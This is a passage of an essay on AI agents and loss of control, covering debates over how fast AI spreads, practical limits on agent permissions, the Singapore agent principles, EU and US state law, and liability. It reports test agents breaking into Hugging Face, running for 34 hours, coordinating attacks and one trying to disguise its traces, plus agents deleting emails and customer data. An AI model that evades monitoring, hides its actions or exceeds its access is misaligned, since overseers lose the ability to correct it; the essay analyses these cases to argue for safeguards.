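Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would affect society slowly even if its capabilities advanced fast. Capabilities did advance very quickly in 2026, and the economic evidence still mostly fits the prediction. McKinsey's survey found few firms scaling up agents in any given business function. Narayanan pointed out in September that AI now writes nearly all the code at many companies, yet these companies still need software engineers, and their output has grown only moderately.

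Large companies are moving faster. The share of them scaling up agents was 40% in 2026, and if it kept rising by 13 percentage points a year, it would pass 75% in 2029. That would be quicker than the adoption of electricity, which took decades, but it would not mean that these companies had handed over their most important decisions.

Slow diffusion gives less protection than Narayanan and Kapoor first thought, because AI can cause some harms before it spreads. Their guide stated that benefits and risks arise when AI is deployed, not when companies develop it. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face were still inside OpenAI's testing systems, and they could cause harm without any other firm first reorganising its work. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) concede that they paid too little attention to risks during development and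 testing, underestimated how fast capabilities could improve in areas such as cybersecurity, and were too confident that companies would take basic precautions. In 2025 they thought that controlling AI without aligning it did not seem particularly hard. They now say that controlling agents is not a solved problem, though they remain cautiously optimistic that, with the right investment, control can keep pace.

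In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio et al.) judged that long autonomous operation was not yet feasible. That judgement is now out of date, as laboratories have since reported test agents that ran for up to 34 hours or organised an attack together. Agents can now work long enough to cause serious trouble before anyone looks. These cases do not show that agents can stop people from taking back control, since staff eventually stopped every run that did not end by itself.

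Kapoor and Narayanan see the incidents as support for their continuity hypothesis, that bad behaviour will become visible while its harms are still limited. They describe the agents as "incompetent at hiding their traces". That is a reasonable reading of the known incidents, but the evidence would not include any that agents hid successfully. One agent in the UK institute's tests tried to disguise its earlier activity, and Anthropic's routine monitoring missed the January incident.

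### What agents have lost after failures

Correction also requires someone to take authority back after noticing a problem. Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, writes that safety concerns took over the debate about AI in September 2026, after the Hugging Face incident and the resignation of the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for developers to "pace the frontier". These reactions fit Jedlička's claim that societies react to AI before the worst has happened.

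However, Sinha has seen similar waves of concern at least once a year since 2023, when an open letter called for a pause on giant AI experiments. In the same month as the latest wave, President Trump told the United Nations that whoever wins the race for "super intelligence" wins. So alarm about AI and pressure to keep developing it can grow at the same time.

The clearest withdrawals of authority from AI agents took place in laboratories. After some tests went wrong, the UK's AI Security Institute and Anthropic began allowing internet access in similar tests only as an exception. These restrictions may last. The institute also paused testing, but only temporarily, and the developers' pauses in training did not affect agents already in use.

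The agents customers use have mostly kept or gained authority. Anthropic, for example, announced even after its incidents that automatic approval would become the default in most of its Claude apps. By contrast, more firms in VentureBeat's surveys expected to keep human approval, but the surveys are weak evidence and covered plans.

This pattern matches the timing test's prediction. A laboratory can easily disconnect a test agent because nobody's daily work depends on it, whereas a firm that has redesigned its work around agents has more to lose. But the same pattern would appear if the tests were simply more dangerous than ordinary use, so it does not prove that dependence stops firms from withdrawing authority. A better test would be to record which customers reduced a widely used agent's permissions after a serious failure, and for how long.

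### How far apart the experts are

Experts disagree widely about how likely people are to lose control. Kulveit and colleagues quote the AI researcher Andrew Critch, who in 2024 gave a 50% chance that humanity would gradually cede control of the Earth to AI in a way that led to extinction. He gave a 40% chance that this would happen between 2030 and 2040. Coxon warned when he resigned that AI could "kill us all by the end of the decade".

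At the other extreme, Newport (2026) argues in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* that nobody knows how to build a superintelligent machine or whether one is possible, and that making language models bigger will not be nearly enough. Narayanan and Kapoor described what they saw as the median outcome without giving probabilities.

These views partly concern different events. Critch and Coxon were talking about extinction, and Newport was answering people who fear machines too capable to control. A tax office could come to depend on an agent no more capable than those of 2026 to collect taxes, and be unable to check its work. Even if Newport is right about superintelligence, that doesn't weaken the case that people can lose control passively.

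*The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026) divides the case for expecting superintelligence soon into three claims: that AI will automate most of the work of improving AI within a few years, that this will quickly produce systems far more capable than any human, and that those systems will transform the world soon afterwards. Williams notes that each claim is about both the direction of change and its speed. The speed matters most for correction, since the same changes spread over 50 years would leave far more time to notice and undo mistakes.

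Much of the disagreement about speed concerns recursive self-improvement, a loop in which AI systems build better AI systems. In the AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2027*, such a loop produces superintelligence. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the project's reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, predicted that the loop would begin within 2 to 10 years and make Narayanan and Kapoor's estimates of what AI cannot do irrelevant. They answer that better software would not remove obstacles outside the software, such as regulation and the need for experiments and for people willing to change how they work.

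*AI 2027* predicts that progress will accelerate rapidly around the time AI automates AI research, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect gradual improvement from year to year. Both camps set out this difference in a joint statement in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*.

They disagree less about which developments would change the outlook. Narayanan and Kapoor write in their guide that they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) defends their framework "unless and until" such a discontinuity occurs. He considers a fully closed loop of AI research a better target for regulation than computing power, because closing the loop would remove the points at which people can still intervene. In a post that he quotes, OpenAI says that fully autonomous self-improvement is not happening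 today, and that pursuing it carelessly could lead to "humans losing practical control over AI development".

Such a loop would be the hardest case for the timing test. AI companies adopt their own models without waiting for the rest of the economy, so slow adoption elsewhere would not delay it. Fewer people at the company might also understand the research behind each new generation of models, so faults would take longer to notice and explain. Kulveit and colleagues' argument does not depend on the loop. Without the loop, people would have more time to correct mistakes, but firms and governments would have the same reasons to keep delegating.

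## Limits that keep delegated authority revocable

An office can take work back from an agent cheaply only if it knows what it has handed over. After two years, the sixty-person office may have no full list of its purchasing agent's permissions, because different people granted them in different months. It could start by writing them down and cutting them to what the work needs:

| | What the purchasing agent may do |
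|---|---|
| Reach | Read the stock list, edit the supplier list and visit the websites of twelve approved suppliers |
| Spend | Up to $500 an order and $10,000 a month, in at most 20 orders a day |
| Sign | Single purchases, but no leases, subscriptions or service contracts |
| Delete | Nothing permanently; a supplier it removes disappears from the list but stays recoverable for 30 days |
| For how long | 90 days, after which its login and card stop working unless the manager renews them |
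| Who can stop it | The manager, her deputy and the bank that issued the card |

### What each limit prevents

The limits on what an agent can reach, sign and delete follow the principle of least privilege, which gives an agent only the access its current task requires. This narrows the gap between what the agent can do and what it is meant to be allowed to do. For example, an agent that misreads an instruction cannot sign a three-year maintenance contract if its login doesn't permit it.

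Least privilege takes time because someone has to predict what access the task needs. If an agent may buy from only twelve suppliers and a thirteenth has the right chair, the agent has to stop and ask, and a busy manager may respond by giving it access to the whole internet. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) quotes Huawei Cloud's advice to people installing OpenClaw, the agent that deleted Summer Yue's emails, "not to grant permissions with a single click to save time".

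Caps work without anyone having to judge individual orders. A limit of 20 orders a day would have cut the faulty agent's weekend spending on paper from $115,200 to $2,400. But caps also block legitimate surges in orders, such as those for an office move, and a manager who raises a cap has to remember to lower it again. Twenty agents with caps of $10,000 a month each can still spend $200,000 a month together, so the office also needs a limit on the total. The bank should enforce that limit, since Knight Capital's $2 million limit blocked nothing. The best evidence for such crude limits comes from circuit breakers in share trading, but exchanges have much more control over trading than a bank has over an agent.

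A delay before irreversible acts helps only if somebody notices the problem in time. If a deleted supplier stayed on an office's list for 30 days and then vanished, nobody would miss it until day 31. Hiding the entry immediately and keeping a copy works better, because anyone who needs the supplier can discover the deletion while the office can still restore the entry. PocketOS's customers noticed their missing bookings the morning after the deletion, so even a one-day recovery period would probably have been enough. Delays are less useful when a deployer competes on speed, and that deployer will want to keep them as short as possible.

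Some limits mainly help people work out afterwards what happened. If the agent uses the manager's login, its orders appear under her name. Traceable identity means the agent has its own credentials, which show which agent acted and on whose behalf. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, for example, signs its web requests cryptographically so that a website can confirm where they came from. Much of the benefit goes to outsiders, such as the owner of a small website who wants to know whose agent is flooding it with enquiries. Being identifiable may even hurt the deployer, because websites can block or overcharge visitors they recognise as agents. Unless websites or the law require identification, deployers therefore have some reason to prefer agents that pass for people.

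Complete records let someone reconstruct an agent's actions and reverse them. But records are easier to store than to read, and Knight's staff generally did not read the 97 emails they had about the fault. Casper and Mindermann report Google's warning that logs can contain sensitive data, which makes a complete log a target for theft.

### Authority that lapses

An expiry date ends an agent's access unless somebody decides to renew it, so nobody has to remember to remove it. The office's agents might open 1,000 website accounts in a year. Those accounts would still exist after the expiry date, but the cards saved in them would stop working.

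Renewals can turn into another stream of requests that people approve without looking. If a manager has twenty agents with five credentials each, and every credential lasts 90 days, she faces about 400 renewals a year. She could reduce the work by letting permissions lapse if the agent has not used them since the last renewal. She would also need a warning before logins expire, so that the payroll agent doesn't lose access on payday.

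An off-switch should leave the work in a state that someone else can take over. If an office stops its invoicing agent halfway through 80 payments and has no reliable record, staff won't know which suppliers still need paying. The agent should therefore finish and record each payment before it starts the next. Google Cloud has proposed grouping an agent's actions into bundles that people can reverse as a unit. IBM's AGENTSAFE framework recommends slowing the agent down first, then cutting it off from sensitive systems, and shutting it down only in critical cases. Buyers rarely see this engineering work in a demonstration, so vendors have little reason to do it well unless buyers test the switch.

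Even a perfect switch is little use if nobody else can do the agent's work. The office could hold drills in which staff buy supplies without the agent. Suppose it holds a one-day drill each month at $300, or $7,200 over two years. As in the earlier example, the cost of taking the work back rises from $2,000 to $32,000 over that time without drills, but suppose it stays at $2,000 with them. The drills then save $30,000 if the office has to take the work back, so they are worth their cost if the chance of that is above 24%. Quarterly drills lower the threshold to 8%, provided that four days of practice a year are enough for staff to keep the skill.

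Nobody seems to have measured whether regular drills without AI preserve skill. The colonoscopy studies only compared doctors before and after they used AI. Drills are also easy to cut, because a rival that skips them saves money every month and may never need the skill. But a drill can reveal problems that no calculation would, such as a supplier that has closed its telephone line and now takes orders only through software.

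### The ten Singapore principles

The Singapore Consensus grew out of a meeting of researchers, companies and government bodies in May 2026. It has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including Yue. Its companion report on agents sets out ten principles:

| Principle | What it asks for |
|---|---|
| Least privilege | Only the access that the current task needs |
| Traceable identity | A way to tell which agent acted, and for whom |
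| Auditability | Records good enough to reconstruct what it did |
| Validated deployment | Tests before release that match the agent's autonomy and setting |
| Adversarial resilience | Defences against hijacking, such as prompt injection |
| Multi-agent stability | Protection against faults that spread from agent to agent |
| Runtime assurance | Checks that the agent still behaves as it did when someone approved it |
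| Interruptibility | Ways to pause, redirect, stop and reverse it that the agent cannot tamper with |
| Legibility | Accounts of its decisions that people can understand |
| Human oversight | Human decisions at set points, depending on risk and reversibility |

The companion report divides the work among the companies that build models and agents, the deployers and the cloud platforms, because none of them controls everything. For example, a developer can offer narrow permissions, but the office deploying the agent decides whether to use them. Casper and Mindermann find that agreement is strongest on principles from ordinary computer security, such as least privilege, and that practice is least mature in systems of many agents.

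The principles rest largely on this agreement among companies and regulators, which is weaker evidence than a measured fall in failures would be. Companies may recommend the same measures because they work, or because they are cheap and already familiar. The companion report describes its findings as exploratory and calls for research on where these practices work in real use.

It also recommends that agents earn more autonomy by performing reliably, which is similar to how the office's purchasing agent got its company card. A clean record may only show that the reviewer missed the errors, so the office should base promotions on tests with planted errors or on independent checks. The office also needs a rule for demotion. Amazon Web Services proposes systems that automatically reduce an agent's autonomy after a security event, so that a manager doesn't have to argue for the reduction once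 everyone relies on the agent.

The most important gap for an office that wants to take authority back is how to retire an agent. Casper and Mindermann leave for later work how to revoke an old agent's credentials, end the background tasks it started, and export the data its successor will need. They also exclude agents that competently pursue the wrong goals. The ten principles are mainly for agents that malfunction or are hijacked or misused.

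### Restricting access before measuring danger

AI companies often tie their safeguards to capability thresholds, adding protection once a model can do something dangerous. In *The Loss of Control Playbook*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) argue that policymakers cannot rely on this approach for loss of control. Researchers disagree about which capabilities matter, what they consist of, and at what level they become dangerous. Capabilities that are harmless separately could also be dangerous in combination. For example, Anthropic's first threshold for AI research was the ability to fully replace an entry-level remote researcher at the company, while Google DeepMind's was having already sped up AI development substantially. A model could plausibly meet only one of these.

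Stix and colleagues propose limiting three things that people can control today:

- The deployment context is the combination of setting and use. An AI system that transcribes old documents for an army is much less risky than one that helps choose targets for it.
- Affordances are the means an agent has of affecting the world, such as an email account or internet access.
- Permissions, in a narrower sense than the usual one, are what the agent may do with those means. It might be able to read a social media site, for example, but not post on it.

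They recommend asking whether the task needs each affordance, listing everything the affordance makes possible, and then restricting permissions to the minimum. Nobody can list everything a web browser makes possible, which is a reason to give the purchasing agent access to only twelve websites instead. They treat critical infrastructure, the military and AI research as high-stakes settings where deployers should sometimes not use AI at all, and they would rule out direct AI control of nuclear weapons whatever the benefits.

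This approach lets the office act without determining how dangerous its agent's model is. But an agent with less access can do less. Stix and colleagues expect economic and strategic pressure to weaken the limits over time, and they warn that more advanced systems might persuade people to grant wider access or find ways around the restrictions. They offer no measurements of how much such limits reduce harm.

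Stix and colleagues also argue that society will probably reach a "state of vulnerability", in which an AI system has enough capability and access to cause a loss of control as soon as something goes wrong. Because even perfectly aligned systems would sometimes malfunction, they think most paths from there eventually end badly. They do not estimate the yearly chance of a disastrous malfunction, though the urgency of the limits depends heavily on it. If the chance were 1% a year, the total chance would take about 69 years to reach one half. At 10% a year, it would take less than seven.

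### The case against fully autonomous agents

Four researchers at Hugging Face, the company whose systems OpenAI's agents later broke into, make a stricter proposal in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh et al., 2025). The paper divides AI systems into five levels by how much of a program the model controls. At the lowest level, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. In the middle, the model chooses among functions that people wrote, so a developer can still block a dangerous function by leaving it out. At the top, the model writes and runs new code beyond any limits set in advance, so it can do things no developer foresaw.

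"Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed" examines how 14 values, including safety, privacy and efficiency, fare as autonomy increases. More autonomous systems can be more helpful, but the risks to safety, security and privacy also grow. The paper concludes that full autonomy has "no clear benefit" and many foreseeable harms, and favours agents that people can still partly control. That conclusion seems too strong, because by the paper's own account each higher level of autonomy offers users more kinds of assistance.

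In 1980, American computers falsely indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were on their way. People discovered the error by comparing separate warning systems. This supports having independent sources of information at least as much as it supports human control, since an officer who had only the faulty screen might have believed it.

In response to the objection that artificial general intelligence, AI with the full range of human abilities, could help solve problems such as climate change and hunger, Mitchell and colleagues argue that people should keep some control over such a system too. This doesn't answer someone who thinks human control would itself prevent some of the benefits, for instance because people would veto ideas that looked as odd as AlphaGo's 37th move.

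The proposal's definition of full autonomy creates a more practical problem. Coding agents already routinely write and run new code, usually within limits on which files and networks they can reach. If these agents count as fully autonomous, the proposal would ban some of the most widely used agents. If the limits exempt them, the proposal only requires every agent to have limits, and the dispute is then about how tight those limits should be. Tightly limited agents can also contribute to passive loss of control, because people can forget how to do the work that the agents do for them.

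Competition makes any voluntary limit fragile. In early 2025, Mitchell and colleagues noted that technology companies had held back agents that make purchases on their own, fearing the agents would drain people's bank accounts. By that September, Google and OpenAI had introduced payment systems for agents.

### What the law requires

*Article 14* of the EU's AI Act, in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, notice anomalies, and override or reverse their output. Overseers must also be able to halt the system "in a safe state". The office's purchasing agent would not normally count as high-risk, but an agent that ranked the office's job applicants would.

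The EU has postponed the rules for stand-alone systems in areas such as employment, education, credit and law enforcement from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. The delay gives firms 16 more months to reorganise around agents before they have to show that anyone can oversee them. For AI built into regulated products, the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives a date of August 2028.

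Article 14 also requires that overseers be able to stay aware of automation bias. Making reviewers aware of the bias is easier than making their decisions accurate, and a provider might try to satisfy the rule with an on-screen warning. Laux and Ruschemeier point out in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that the Act divides responsibility for this bias unevenly between providers and deployers. The provider designs the screen, but the deployer decides how much time a reviewer has for each case. An inspector can quickly check a stop button, but would need a test such as planting errors to find out whether reviewers catch mistakes. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) addresses this problem.

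For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border work. If each catches 80% of errors independently, together they catch 96%. If each catches only 13.6%, as the testers in Anthropic's experiment did, together they catch 25%. The second check adds nothing if the second person trusts the first.

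California and New York require developers of the most powerful models to report critical safety incidents. California allows 15 days from discovery, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). New York's law takes effect in January 2027 and allows 72 hours, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The shorter deadline has a limited effect because both periods start only when the developer knows that something has happened. Anthropic once took about seven months to notice an incident. A 72-hour deadline would have brought that report forward by only 12 days compared with California's.

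Under both laws, a loss of control also counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, so the break-in at Hugging Face would not have qualified on that ground. It might have qualified as deception. New York's definition, quoted in IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*, includes a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk. A deployer like PocketOS has no duty to report under either law.

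Little of what developers report will reach the people who buy agents. According to CalMatters (2025), California shares the reports with legislators and the governor, and companies can have trade secrets removed first. New York also keeps the reports from the public and will publish only anonymised totals, starting in 2028. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, it is unclear what will happen after a report is made in California. New York cut its maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million before the law took effect. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, the threshold for the stricter duties, the new maximum is 0.2% of revenue. Both states also require large developers to send them regular summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, in New York every three months. This requirement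 is more useful, because several of the incidents of 2026 began inside a developer's own systems.

### Who pays when an agent causes harm

Software cannot own property or pay damages, so liability falls on people and companies, usually starting with the deployer. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about refunds. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The award was only about 800 Canadian dollars, but the reasoning would apply equally to an agent that signs contracts.

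Someone who has no contract with the deployer generally has a harder case, and often has to prove that the deployer was careless. Proving this requires knowing what the agent did and what limits it had. Complete records may give the deployer's opponents evidence, so liability without a duty to keep records can discourage good logging. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive partly corrects this. It treats software as a product, makes manufacturers liable for defects even if they were not careless, and lets courts presume a defect if a manufacturer withholds relevant evidence. It covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, but only individuals can claim, and it doesn't cover data they use for work. A company in PocketOS's position would have to rely on its contracts, in which software suppliers commonly cap their liability.

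Blame is also hard to divide in the PocketOS case. Anthropic made the model, Cursor made the agent, Railway issued a key that worked for everything and stored the backups with the data, and PocketOS left the key in a file and had no recent separate copy of its data. Railway could probably have prevented the loss most easily. A rule that made only the deployer pay would give a company like Railway little reason to act before the first accident.

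Liability also stops working when the loss exceeds what the responsible company owns. A start-up with $1 million that causes $10 million of damage can pay at most a tenth of it, so in the earlier model of reviews its share of the loss, s, cannot exceed 0.1, whatever a court decides. Compulsory insurance would help, and insurers would have good reason to check an agent's permissions before setting a price. But Casper and Mindermann describe the methods for pricing agents' failures and attributing responsibility for them as still at an early stage, so insurers cannot yet reliably reward an office for keeping its agent's permissions narrow.
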